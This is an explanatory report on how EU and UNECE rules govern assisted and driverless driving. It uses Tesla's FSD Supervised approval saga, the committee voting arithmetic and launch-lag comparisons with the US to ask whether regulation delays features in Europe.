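During hands-off driving, the driver must still watch the road and be able to take the wheel at once, and the car must check that he is doing so. If he ignores its warnings, it must bring itself to a stop. The maker must design the system to follow national traffic rules in any manoeuvre the system starts. When the driver starts one, the system only assists, and he must follow the rules himself. He is responsible in both cases. UNECE also discourages makers from marketing such systems under terms that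 national authorities consider misleading.

UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that driver monitoring can detect when drivers turn their heads but not when their minds wander. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) emphasizes this weakness and argues that better systems make drivers less attentive while leaving them fully liable. At a January 2026 meeting of GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles, China asked whether anyone had checked the safety of the earlier versions before extending them, and Norway worried that the new text would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The chair of the drafting group replied that each phase adds new uses and does not correct faults in the previous one, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). That doesn't really answer China's question,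 but GRVA endorsed the amendments.

A UN Regulation also has to be added to the EU's own list of requirements. The European Commission did not add DCAS to the list for mass-produced cars until June 2026, through *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), 21 months after Regulation 171 took effect. BMW already held an approval for hands-off motorway driving by April 2026.

### Driverless vehicles and the limit of 1,500

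The Commission adopted its own rules for vehicles that need no driver, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, in August 2022. They cover vehicles carrying people or goods within a set area, vehicles running between fixed points on a set route, and automated valet parking. They do not cover a private car that its owner could send anywhere.

The maker must show that the system handles a list of traffic scenarios, pass an audit of how it manages safety, and set a target for the remaining risk. The Commission suggested an indicative target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. A vehicle averaging 40 km/h would cover 400 million kilometres in that time, so nobody can check the target by test driving before release. Makers have to support it with a safety case based on simulation and argument.

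The rules let a maker register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year across the Union, because the Commission used an existing scheme for small production runs. It planned to adopt rules for unlimited numbers by July 2024, but missed that date. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made the first exception in March 2026, for valet parking, and the June change to the EU's list put it into effect. The parking software may drive at up to 30 km/h and must stop for the smallest person it is able to detect, including on ramps and behind bends. The limit still applies to driverless taxis and lorries as of December 2026.

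The American exemption has a similar limit of 2,500 vehicles a year, but only vehicles without standard controls need the exemption. The European limit has probably not stopped anyone from launching yet, since services are still small. It matters more to a company deciding whether to develop a purpose-built taxi for Europe, because the company would have to recover its costs from a short production run.

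### Germany's law on driverless vehicles

The 2022 rules left traffic law to the member states, so they do not require any country to open any area to driverless vehicles. In a country with no law on driverless vehicles, an approved vehicle may have no legal way to operate on public roads.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in operating areas that state authorities approve, once the KBA has licensed the vehicles. Within its area, a vehicle must be able to do all the driving and obey traffic law by itself. If it can continue only by breaking the law, it must stop somewhere safe. It must also avoid harm, and where harm is unavoidable it must put human life first, without weighing people by age, sex or any other personal characteristic.

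The technical supervisor whom the law requires does not steer the vehicle or have to watch it constantly. When the vehicle gets stuck, such as behind a lorry unloading across a solid line, it can propose a manoeuvre, and the supervisor either approves the manoeuvre or switches the vehicle off. The keeper must maintain the vehicle, have it checked regularly, store data on its operation, and insure both themselves and the supervisor. The law thus assigns a driver's duties to particular people, which the EU's vehicle rules could not do.

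### Why the AI Act hardly applies

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, would seem to cover driving software. Under the Act, AI is high-risk when it is a safety component of a product that an outside body must assess. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

But the Act sets vehicles apart, along with aircraft, ships and trains, because the EU's legislators wanted to keep the existing approval systems rather than add another. A carmaker therefore does not need a separate assessment of its driving software under the AI Act. Instead, the Act amended the vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules involving AI safety components. The requirements can apply to carmakers only after the Commission has written them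 into vehicle rules.

The Commission used these powers for both of its 2026 changes on valet parking. It adopted the changes in March, before most of the AI Act applied, and did not cite the Act as a reason. AI in a car that is unrelated to safety, such as a dashboard chatbot, does not get this special treatment.

### Article 39, for features that no rule covers

Article 39 of the 2018 regulation lets a maker apply for approval of new technology that is incompatible with an existing requirement. Ford used it for hands-off motorway driving, and Tesla for FSD Supervised.

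The maker must explain why its technology cannot meet the requirement and describe the effects on safety and the environment. It must also describe the measures that make the product at least as safe as the requirement would, and prove this with test results. Zoox had to meet much the same standard, but NHTSA could decide for the whole country alone. A European authority needs permission from the Commission, which needs a vote of the member states.

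While it waits, the authority may grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country. It must inform the Commission and the other member states without delay and send them the evidence. Any other member state may then accept the approval on its own territory by notifying the first authority in writing. Article 39 sets no deadline or criteria for this. A country that does not respond has not accepted the approval, whereas for small production runs approved nationally, no response within two months counts as acceptance. A maker with a provisional approval can therefore build up a European market country by country, as Tesla has done.

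The Commission then submits a draft decision to the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles (TCMV), in which each member state has a representative. Article 39 lets the Commission limit an authorisation, such as to a maximum number of vehicles, but the resulting approval must be valid for at least 36 months. If the Commission formally refuses, the authority must revoke the provisional approval six months later. Cars built under it before then may still go on sale in the countries that accepted it. The drafters did not address what happens to software that owners of older cars have downloaded, so they evidently had hardware in mind.

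### How the vote works

A draft passes the TCMV if at least 15 of the 27 member states vote for it and those states contain at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) sets the EU's population for 2026 at 452.2 million, so supporters must represent at least 293.9 million people. The Council of the European Union updates these figures every January.

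States can block a draft in two ways. Thirteen states of any size can withhold their votes, which leaves only 14 in favour. The 13 smallest could do this with less than a tenth of the population. Alternatively, four or more states that together have more than 35 per cent of the population, or 158.3 million people, can withhold theirs. Germany, France and Italy have 47 per cent of the population between them, but they cannot block a draft if the other 24 states vote in favour. Germany and France have 152.1 million people and need two partners with a little over 6 million between them, such as Denmark and Malta.

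An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the majority is a share of all member states, including those that abstain. If Germany abstains, the states in favour must represent about 80 per cent of the rest of the Union's population. If the chair takes the vote in writing, however, a state that neither objects nor expressly abstains counts as agreeing.

Blocking a draft is easier than defeating it, because a negative opinion also needs 15 states with 65 per cent of the population. If neither side reaches that majority, the committee gives no opinion. *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) lets the Commission take a failed draft to an appeal committee, where the member states vote again under the same majority rule but with different consequences.

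| Result of the vote | In the TCMV | In the appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | The Commission must authorise | The Commission must authorise |
| Qualified majority against | The Commission may not authorise, but can amend the draft or appeal | The Commission may not authorise |
| Neither | The Commission may not authorise, but can amend the draft or appeal | The Commission may authorise |

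A blocking minority can stop a draft in the TCMV, but the Commission may get to make the final decision on appeal. The appeal takes up to about three months from the first vote. The Commission might still hesitate to overrule a large group of governments on road safety. In 2011 it promised to avoid going against a predominant view in the appeal committee on sensitive subjects such as consumer health.

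A failed vote does not cancel the approvals countries have already given. Under Article 39, a provisional approval ends only when the Commission adopts a decision to refuse, and the committee has to pass that decision too. If neither acceptance nor refusal wins a majority, the feature appears, from the wording, to remain legal in the countries that accepted it and unavailable in the rest.

### What an authorisation commits the EU to

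Under Article 40, once the Commission authorises a new technology, it must immediately start adapting the rules that prevented ordinary approval. If one of those rules is a UN Regulation, the Commission must propose an amendment in Geneva. When the amendment takes effect, any restrictions on the original authorisation are lifted, and other makers can seek ordinary approval under the amended rules.

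In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), a letter to the Commission about FSD Supervised, ETSC argued that a vote to authorise the system would in effect set policy on whether hands-off driving belongs on Europe's city streets, in a committee where safety groups cannot speak. It asked for public discussions before the vote. Its criticism of the procedure is fair. The Commission has to publish the committee's agendas, draft decisions and voting results, but outsiders cannot question the evidence or the people who assessed it. NHTSA, by contrast, took public comments before it exempted Zoox's vehicle.

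The letter overstates how much the vote settles. Article 40 requires the Commission to propose a change, but WP.29 does not have to accept it. Countries outside the Union that apply Regulation 171 also vote, and according to ETSC, the United Kingdom and Japan wanted to pause all work on DCAS in the spring of 2026. If the UN text does not change, the country that gave the first approval can ask the Commission to extend that approval, and the member states vote again.

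## How has Tesla's supervised driving system fared in European approval?

By early December 2026, FSD Supervised was legal in twelve of the EU's 27 countries, six years after the first American owners received it and eight months after the Dutch regulator, RDW, approved it. To sell it in the other fifteen, Tesla needs either each country's consent or a vote in favor by the TCMV, the committee of member states, which has met twice since the Dutch approval without voting.

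### From the American release to the Dutch approval

Tesla opened the system to all North American buyers in November 2022. In September 2024 it published a schedule that put the European launch in the first quarter of 2025, if regulators agreed. At about the same time it began working with RDW on an Article 39 exemption.

No approval came in early 2025. That November, Tesla announced that RDW had committed to approving the system in February 2026. EVDances' *Tesla's Claim of Imminent Approval* recounts that RDW answered that February was only a target and asked Tesla owners to stop lobbying. Owners were writing to regulators because Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had encouraged them to at a shareholder meeting. Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) reports that a Norwegian official complained that his agency would need a lot of effort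 "to answer misled consumers". Ivan Komusanac, who handles EU policy for Tesla, apologised to him and wrote that such emails "are usually not helpful for the approval process".

RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026, just over a year after Tesla's original launch window closed.

### What RDW examined and what it kept secret

RDW has published an outline of its review but not the results. It tested the system on a track and on public roads, and concluded that the system makes roads safer if drivers use it correctly. RDW relied heavily on the car's driver monitoring. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel, and the car warns the driver if they are not. Drivers who keep ignoring the warnings cannot switch the system on again for a while.

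Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that the Dutch regulator RDW called FSD Supervised "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April but "at least as safe" in June, and gave no data for either statement. The June wording is closer to the legal test in Article 39, which requires new technology to be at least as safe as the rule it departs from. A system can meet that test without preventing any crashes, so the Dutch approval does not confirm Tesla's claim that its software saves lives.

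RDW also declined to tell Reuters how it had measured the system's performance, and it did not explain how its conclusions could reveal a trade secret. Oliver Carsten, a transport safety professor at the University of Leeds who has worked on European rules for automated driving, saw no reason for the secrecy. Six days after the approval, ETSC asked in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) whether RDW had tested the car at night and in other countries, how reliably the car notices a phone in the driver's hand, and how hands-off driving affects reaction times. The answers would be of little use to a competitor. "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively," RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Reuters that month.

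RDW shares some of its evidence with other governments, so they know more than the public does. Norway's road authority, which has seen RDW's data, told drivers that Tesla's published statistics make the system look safer than RDW's data does. Authorities in six countries, including Norway, Germany and Denmark, also refused to release the evidence they had.

In June, Kirkham and Mannes reported in *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* that Tesla had given its own safety figures to the Dutch and Swedish authorities. Ten of the eleven researchers Reuters consulted considered the figures misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and said it had relied on its own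 tests. If so, the flawed figures did not affect the Dutch approval, but that approval then depends entirely on tests that nobody outside government can check.

### The emails between Tesla and RDW

In October, Reuters reported on hundreds of pages of emails it had obtained between Tesla and regulators in seven countries. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW that starting vehicle tests by the end of the month was "mission critical for our leadership", and that the leadership would judge RDW's goodwill by whether it met that date.

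In April 2025 Tesla disputed a €365,000 bill from RDW for five months of work. Tesla called this an "extremely high cost" and said it would not pay until it had an hour-by-hour account of every RDW employee's time. It also objected to paying for five of them to visit its factory near Berlin. A week later an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the agency could "adjust or reduce the required effort". A few hundred drivers paying the American subscription price would cover the bill in a year, so Tesla could easily afford it. For a startup the size of comma.ai, it would be a serious cost of entering Europe.

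Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, lists further concessions. Tesla argued that its own test reports should be enough without an inspector travelling to watch, and RDW offered to monitor some of the tests remotely. Tesla also resisted a meeting about its over-the-air updates, and an RDW employee replied that the agency did not want to "dive too deep in technical details". This exchange is the most worrying, because an approval means little if the authority does not understand how the maker will change the software afterwards.

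In April 2025 a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document, and wrote that Tesla could not supply more information until the two sides had settled the matter. RDW replied that manufacturers can always ask for an exemption from disclosure.

Five specialists in automated vehicle regulation who read Tesla's exchanges with RDW for Reuters doubted RDW's impartiality, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters investigation. RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is routine in an assessment and does not compromise it. Nothing Reuters quotes shows that RDW passed the car on a test it had failed. But Tesla did negotiate over how closely RDW would examine it, and sometimes got what it wanted.

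Tesla then sought support from other governments. It lobbied Sweden four days after the Dutch approval, before Swedish officials had seen any documentation. It also sent regulators an "evidence dashboard" about the system's safety. Seven researchers told Reuters that the dashboard contained no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

### Recognition country by country

Eleven member states have followed the Netherlands.

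| Country | When it approved the system |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | 10 April 2026 (the original approval) |
| Lithuania | May |
| Estonia | 29 May |
| Denmark | By 12 June |
| Belgium | By 12 June, with some tests still to pass |
| Slovenia | By 10 September |
| Czech Republic | By 21 September |
| Croatia, Finland and Slovakia | Between September and 13 November |
| Latvia | By 26 October |
| Italy | 20 November |

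The early approvals came quickly and mostly from small countries. ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) describes a test programme of about 5,000 kilometres in Flanders. That is less than a third of one per cent of the European mileage that RDW drew on. In May the Greek government announced a bill to authorise the system, but Greece was not on the list of approving countries in Herger's *Tesla FSD Now Permitted in 11 European Countries* (2026), published in November.

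Countries that accept the approval also depend on RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, to monitor the system. At a meeting of the EU's motor vehicle working group on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would also analyse reports from those countries. According to ETSC, RDW said that if something happened in one of them, it would contact that country's authorities to discuss it.

EU-wide approval moved more slowly. Tesla had expected it by the end of September. Dutch officials presented their case on 5 May to the TCMV, which was due to meet again on 30 June. A vote due in October slipped to December, mainly because governments objected to the system's speeding. The December meeting then moved from the 1st to the 7th and finally to the 15th, according to Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026). The Commission's draft agenda for that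 meeting was the first to mention a possible vote.

### What governments objected to, and what Tesla changed

Speeding caused the most trouble. Until November, European drivers could set the car to exceed the posted limit by up to 50 per cent. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the car could do 75 and would hit a pedestrian with 2.25 times as much energy as at the limit, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. Hans Nordin, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency, wrote on 15 April that he was "quite surprised" to learn that Tesla allowed speeding at all.

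The Swedish Transport Administration, a separate body, wrote to the TCMV that month to recommend a vote against the system unless Tesla removed the ability to speed (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). Denmark and Estonia accepted the feature on the grounds that the driver remains responsible for his speed. That is legally correct, but the same reasoning would justify letting a car do almost anything that a driver could stop.

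On 3 November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin by which cars using the system may exceed the speed limit from 50 to 10 per cent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). A car can now do 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, with 1.21 times the kinetic energy it would have at the limit. The cut removes most of the danger, but the Swedish Transport Administration had asked for no speeding at all. The cap works only if the car knows the speed limit, which it estimates from its cameras and map data. In September a Belgian safety group found that the system often misreads speed limits, Claims Journal reported.

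France was worried about driver monitoring as well as speed. Nordic officials had noted that drivers could get around the features meant to stop phone use. Finland's transport agency praised the system for often making safer decisions than a human driver, but doubted that drivers could safely take over if it made a sudden mistake. Tesla has since tightened the monitoring and required drivers to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. These changes do not answer ETSC's wider objection that drivers come to rely too heavily on such systems.

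Driving on ice has had less attention. In January 2026 Jukka Juhola, an official at the Finnish agency, asked other regulators whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. Nordic regulators also wondered how the car would handle moose. None of the changes Reuters has reported concerns ice, and the new rule about holding the wheel does not apply at 80 km/h. Finland still accepted the approval shortly before winter.

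The objection to the system's name was the easiest for Tesla to address. Nordin had asked in January whether "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" could mislead buyers about what the car can do, and the German transport ministry later called the name misleading. In October, Tesla renamed the system in Europe to Tesla Assisted Driving.

Tesla and the authorities have made no comparable concession on secrecy. The committee still meets in private, and ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) criticises this practice.

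### How the European version differs from the American one

| Function | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Where it drives | City streets and motorways | City streets and motorways, in the countries that have approved it |
| Speed | Five driving modes, from Sloth, which stays below the limit, to Mad Max, which exceeds it most aggressively | No such modes. The driver can set a margin of up to 10 per cent above the limit |
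| Hands | May leave the wheel while the driver watches the road | May leave the wheel if they are ready to take over at once, but must hold it above 130 km/h |
| Inattentive driver | Warnings, then suspension of the feature | Warnings, then a temporary block on using the feature |
| Changes to the software | Tesla releases them without permission | Tesla needs RDW's consent for changes to what it approved |
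| Name | FSD (Full Self-Driving) Supervised | Tesla Assisted Driving |

The two versions do much the same job, and the largest visible difference is how fast they will drive.

### Why Germany, Italy and France came round

The German transport minister, Steffen Bilger, met Tesla in September to discuss technical details and liability. They agreed on the 10 per cent margin, and Tesla offered the new name. After securing these two changes, Bilger said on 6 October that Germany would push for quick approval across the EU and would consider acting alone if that failed. He wanted Tesla drivers to have the benefits of assisted driving throughout the EU as soon as possible (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). By early December Germany had still not recognised the Dutch approval, so its drivers were waiting for the vote.

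Italy's move owed more to politics. Its transport minister, Matteo Salvini, announced the provisional approval on 20 November, after what he described as a technical feasibility check, and presented it as getting ahead of the European process (Sky TG24, *Tesla, da Mit ok a omologazione provvisoria sistema guida assistita*, 2026). Santucci called the decision a victory for Musk and Salvini (*L'Italia dà il via libera alla guida autonoma di Tesla*, 2026). But Italy acted after Tesla had cut the speed margin, so it did not have to defend the feature that caused the most trouble elsewhere.

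France changed its position the most. In July its minister said the country would not approve the system in its current form, citing speeding and weak driver monitoring. In September France said it would run its own tests. On 4 December the transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced that France would vote yes, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). By then Tesla had changed both things France had complained about. The ministry also asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely in France and respond promptly to drivers' feedback there.

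Sweden, France and Germany got these changes because they could withhold their votes, while the countries that recognised the approval in May and June accepted the 50 per cent margin. RDW had approved the original margin after more than 18 months of study, so the vote led to changes that one would expect from a safety review.

### Counting the votes

The table counts the countries that have backed EU-wide approval together with those that have only recognised the Dutch approval, and compares them with the majority needed for authorisation.

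| | States | Population | Share of the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back EU-wide approval: the Netherlands, Germany and France | 3 | 170 million | 37.6% |
| Have recognised the Dutch approval: the other eleven | 11 | 111 million | 24.5% |
| Both groups together | 14 | 281 million | 62.1% |
| Needed | 15 | 294 million | 65% |

Even if every country in the table votes yes, Tesla is one state and about 13 million people short. A yes vote from Spain, Poland or Romania alone could close the gap. Greece would bring the number of states to 15, but the total population would still be about two and a half million too small.

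Recognising the approval also does not commit a country to voting yes. Estonia had recognised it by June but was still undecided about its vote. Losing Italy would leave the supporters more than 70 million people short, a gap they could close only by winning over several large countries. The draft may also change before the meeting. According to Jakobi, the Commission confirmed in early December that Tesla must make further safety changes before it can get EU-wide approval.

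Musk told shareholders on 3 December that he expected EU approval that month. After the French announcement this is plausible, but approval depends on countries that have not declared a position. Reuters reports that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals, but under Article 39 the Commission would also have to issue a formal refusal for that to happen.

### Where the time went

A yes vote by the committee on 15 December would come 49 months after Tesla opened the system to all North American buyers. For roughly the first 23 of those months, no European authority is known to have been reviewing it. Tesla could legally have applied earlier under Article 39, which had been available since 2020. It may have needed the time to adapt its software to European roads. It may also have been waiting for UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, at about the time the Dutch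 review began.

The review took about 18 months, but vehicle tests took up only part of that time. Tesla was still emailing RDW to press for the tests to start in late November 2024, which leaves at most about 16 months for testing before the approval, unless the email was about a later round of tests. Tesla caused some of the delay by withholding information in April 2025 while it argued about confidentiality, and by disputing the bill that same month. The published emails do not show how much time either dispute added, or whether testing stopped during the disputes.

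The member states' process took up the last eight months of the delay, but Tesla is partly responsible for this period too. Regulators objected to the speed margin within days of the approval, yet RDW did not approve the lower one until 3 November, and the Netherlands sent the other governments the revised list of changes a week later. If Tesla had proposed a 10 per cent margin from the start, the committee might have voted in October, although France would still have wanted stricter monitoring. Only the final two weeks of the delay, from 1 to 15 December, were due purely to the committee's calendar, and the Commission gave no reason for them.

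## How much later do driving features reach Europe, and are the rules the cause?

Tesla's Dutch customers got FSD Supervised 41 months after the system opened to all buyers in North America. GM's hands-off motorway system is arriving in Europe about nine years after its American release, but Mercedes-Benz sold its Level 3 system in Germany more than a year and a half before it sold it in the United States. European rules clearly delayed some launches, probably by one to two years where a maker had the feature ready and wanted to sell it, but they explain only part of the longest delays. For driverless taxis, the rules have probably mattered less so far than money and the kind of business European carmakers chose to be in.

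### Launch dates

The launch lag is the number of months between a feature's first release to ordinary customers in the United States and its first release to customers in any EU country. A negative figure means Europe was first. Carmakers often release a feature in stages or on one model at a time, so the approximate figures could shift by a few months.

| Feature | First US customers | First EU customers | Launch lag in months |
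|---|---|---|---|
| GM Super Cruise (hands-off, motorways) | Autumn 2017 | Launch announced in November 2026 | About 110 |
| Ford BlueCruise (hands-off, motorways) | Second half of 2021 | Second half of 2023, Germany | About 24 |
| BMW's motorway assistant (hands-off) | Late 2022 | October 2023, Germany | About 11 |
| Tesla FSD Supervised | November 2022 | April 2026, Netherlands | 41 |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot (Level 3) | Around the end of 2023 | May 2022, Germany | About −19 |
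| Mercedes-Benz's motorway assistant (hands-off) | December 2026, selected Californians | From the end of 2026, Germany | About 0 |
| Paid robotaxi rides with an operator in the car | December 2018, Phoenix | April 2026, Zagreb | 88 |

Super Cruise has the longest lag. It steers and controls speed on motorways that GM has mapped, while a camera checks that the driver is looking ahead. GM launched it in North America in 2017 and in China in 2022 (Stopford, *What it'll take for GM's clever hands-free driving system*). In November 2024, GM's head of Europe, Pere Brugal, hoped to launch it in Europe "as early as 2025" if the law allowed, and GM was working with European authorities on approval (Bluewin, *The company General Motors wants to bring its automated driving system*, 2024). GM missed that date. *Cette marque américaine cherche à séduire en Europe* (Cassoret, 2026) describes the version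 that GM's luxury brand, Cadillac, announced in November 2026, which works at up to 130 km/h and comes on three electric SUVs.

Ford's BlueCruise does much the same job. Regulation 79 gave carmakers no ordinary way to get hands-off steering approved, so Ford needed an Article 39 exemption. The United Kingdom, which left the EU's approval system with Brexit, allowed BlueCruise in April 2023, and Germany and Spain followed later that year. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Ford's BlueCruise gains approval in 15 European countries* reports that the European Commission's approval in July 2024 brought the total to 15 European countries. InsideEVs lists the 12 new ones, which include France, Italy and Poland. Drivers in those 12 countries got BlueCruise about three years after Americans did.

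BMW's lag was shorter. In late 2022 it launched a new 7 Series that Americans could drive hands-free on motorways. The model went on sale in Germany at about the same time, but without that function. BMW first offered it in Germany in October 2023, on the 5 Series.

Mercedes-Benz launched its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany before the United States. The KBA approved it under Regulation 157 in December 2021, and German customers could order it from May 2022. No federal rule prevented a launch in the United States, but the company sought clearance from Nevada and California, which granted it in January and June 2023. The first American customers got the system around the end of 2023. In Germany, a regulation specified what a Level 3 system had to do, and the law already specified what the driver could do while the system was driving. American federal law did neither, so in this case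 a detailed rule may have sped up the launch. BMW's Level 3 system went on sale in Germany in 2024 and never reached American customers.

Mercedes-Benz's new hands-off motorway system, which is Level 2, will reach Germany and the United States at nearly the same time. The company is introducing it step by step in both countries from the end of 2026 and plans to offer assisted driving from start to destination in both in the first half of 2027, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026). The American launch of the motorway system may be slower. Certain Californian customers get early access in December 2026, and the rest of the country waits until spring, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

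The four hands-off motorway systems came out in the United States in 2017, 2021, 2022 and 2026, and the lag in reaching Europe shrank each time. European rules loosened over the same period, first through Article 39 and then through Regulation 171. But the two systems with long lags came from American companies, and the two with short lags came from German ones. Companies favoring their home markets could produce the same pattern without any change in the rules.

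### Driverless taxis and buses

Waymo began charging a small group of customers for rides in Phoenix in December 2018, with a safety driver behind the wheel. It opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six metropolitan areas.

Europe's robotaxi services are far smaller than America's. Verne, a Croatian company, opened a paid service in Zagreb in April 2026, using software from the Chinese developer Pony.ai. It began with a trained operator in each car, so the fair comparison is with Waymo's service in 2018 rather than in 2020. That gives the 88-month gap in the table above.

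| Place | Operator | Stage | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six US metropolitan areas | Waymo | Paid rides with nobody at the wheel | About 3,000 (December 2025) |
| Mainly Las Vegas and San Francisco | Zoox | Rides in a vehicle with no steering wheel | 105 (July 2026) |
| Zagreb | Verne | Paid rides, opened with an operator in each car | About 10 (April 2026) |
| Hamburg | MOIA, part of Volkswagen | Trials with safety drivers | Up to 20 planned |
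| Eastern Switzerland | PostBus, with Baidu of China | Tests from December 2025, public service planned by early 2027 | Up to 25 planned |

Waymo alone had about 300 times as many vehicles as Verne started with. Uber and the Chinese developer Momenta announced tests in Munich for 2026. Waymo announced in October 2025 that it would carry passengers in London in 2026, and the British company Wayve planned a pilot there with Uber. The British government brought forward small commercial pilots to spring 2026 because most of its Automated Vehicles Act will not apply until the second half of 2027.

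A few European services have gone further on a small scale. In 2025 the Chinese company WeRide began running a minibus with no operator on board around a business park near Valence, in south-eastern France. A new Swiss ordinance has allowed driverless vehicles on approved routes since March 2025. That November, WeRide received a permit to run cars without anyone at the wheel in the Furttal, a valley near Zurich.

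More services may follow. In October 2026, at an event in Berlin, the chip company Nvidia presented robotaxi, van and lorry projects from companies including Volkswagen, Volvo Cars, Mercedes-Benz and the Estonian ride-hailing firm Bolt. According to Potter, in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, none was yet a full commercial service on public roads, and most still needed approval.

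Waymo's fleet is evidence against blaming this gap on Europe's requirement for approval before release. California requires more permits before launch than any other state where Waymo runs a large service, yet about 1,700 of the 2,500 cars Waymo had in November 2025 were there. Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week that autumn, mostly in Chinese cities that also grant permits in stages. Companies have built large driverless fleets under prior approval when they had working software and cities that wanted the service.

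Germany's 2021 law, by contrast, gave permission in principle, but this was evidently not enough to bring services onto the road, as no operating licence had been issued by April 2026. The several approvals that an operator needs may have discouraged applicants. But if the process were the main obstacle, finished vehicles would probably have been waiting for KBA approval, and there was little sign of that for most of the period since 2021. The vehicles in Nvidia's Berlin presentation could form such a queue, so approval may delay the next few launches more than it delayed past ones.

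### Where the rules did cause a wait

BMW's 11-month lag is the best evidence that European rules delayed a finished feature. BMW sells many cars in Germany, knows its motorways and was already selling the same model there, but German buyers could not use the function that American buyers had. The most plausible reason is that the KBA could not approve hands-off steering under Regulation 79, so BMW needed special permission.

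Ford's lag to Germany was about twice as long, at about two years. Ford had to adapt its system to European roads and signs as well as get permission, and no public source shows how much of that time each took. After Germany, the procedure took up to another year to bring the system to the other EU countries. Tesla's experience is similar, since the member states have been considering its system for eight months.

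A yes vote on 15 December would end a 49-month wait for Tesla's system. European authorities are known to have been considering it for only the last 26 of those months, so the rules can account for roughly 26 months of the wait at most, and for less after subtracting the delay that Tesla itself caused.

GM's record gives less support for blaming the rules. About 86 of the 110 months had passed by November 2024, when Brugal talked about seeking approval. Even if regulators caused all of the delay after that, they would account for less than a quarter of the total.

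### Makers that did not apply

GM's absence from the European market explains most of the nine-year gap better than WP.29's rules do, because an authority cannot delay a feature that nobody has asked it to approve. In 2017, the year Super Cruise came out, GM sold Opel and Vauxhall, its European brands, to the French group PSA. It then had very few new cars in Europe to put the system in until Cadillac returned with electric models in 2023.

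The problem with this explanation is that the rules may be the reason a maker does not apply. Until WP.29 amended Regulation 171 in 2025, the only route for hands-off driver assistance was Article 39, whose timing and outcome were uncertain. A maker might reasonably have spent the money elsewhere, and regulators would have no record of that decision.

Cadillac and Mercedes-Benz were announcing hands-off systems for Europe by November 2026, five months after the EU adopted Regulation 171 for mass-produced cars. BMW had obtained its newer approval, for hands-off driving with automated lane changes, by April, according to RDW. This timing suggests that some makers had been waiting for an ordinary approval route. But Ford and BMW had both launched in 2023 without one, so the old rules were an obstacle that a determined company could get past.

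### Road data and market size

Some systems work only on roads their makers have mapped in detail. GM's Super Cruise needs a map that a contractor makes with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Stopford reports that Jeff Miller, the system's product manager, told Australian journalists that mapping a country typically costs millions of dollars and takes about two years. GM doesn't consider the commercial maps made by TomTom and Mobileye precise enough. It started with 130,000 miles of North American roads in 2017 and had mapped about 600,000 by 2025.

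Other launches also depended on mapping. Before a South Korean launch planned for late 2025, GM prepared a network of more than 14,000 miles of expressways and main roads. In the Middle East, GM introduced Super Cruise after Saudi Arabia's surveying and mapping authority approved it, according to EVMagz.

But mapping cannot explain a nine-year wait. Ford had 82,744 miles of European motorway ready for BlueCruise by 2024, three years after its American launch. Mapping also explains little of Tesla's 41-month wait to bring FSD Supervised to Europe, because the system steers mainly by camera and does not need a lidar survey of each road.

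Mapping costs matter most when a carmaker has few customers to spread them over. GM charges Americans $250 a year for Super Cruise after a free trial, according to *GM's Super Cruise Is Now In Over Half A Million Cars* (Dnistran, 2025). If mapping a country cost $5 million, GM would need 20,000 customers to pay for a full year to recover that sum. Its Cadillac brand would struggle to find that many in Europe, where the Vistiq SUV went on sale in 2025 in only Sweden, Germany, France and Switzerland, at about €100,000 (Krivevski, 2025).

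A Commission authorisation applies throughout the Union, but Ford's 2024 list of countries included only 14 of the 27 member states, leaving out Romania, Ireland and the Baltic states, among others. Ford probably chose countries where it expected sales to justify the work, though some countries' traffic laws may also have played a part.

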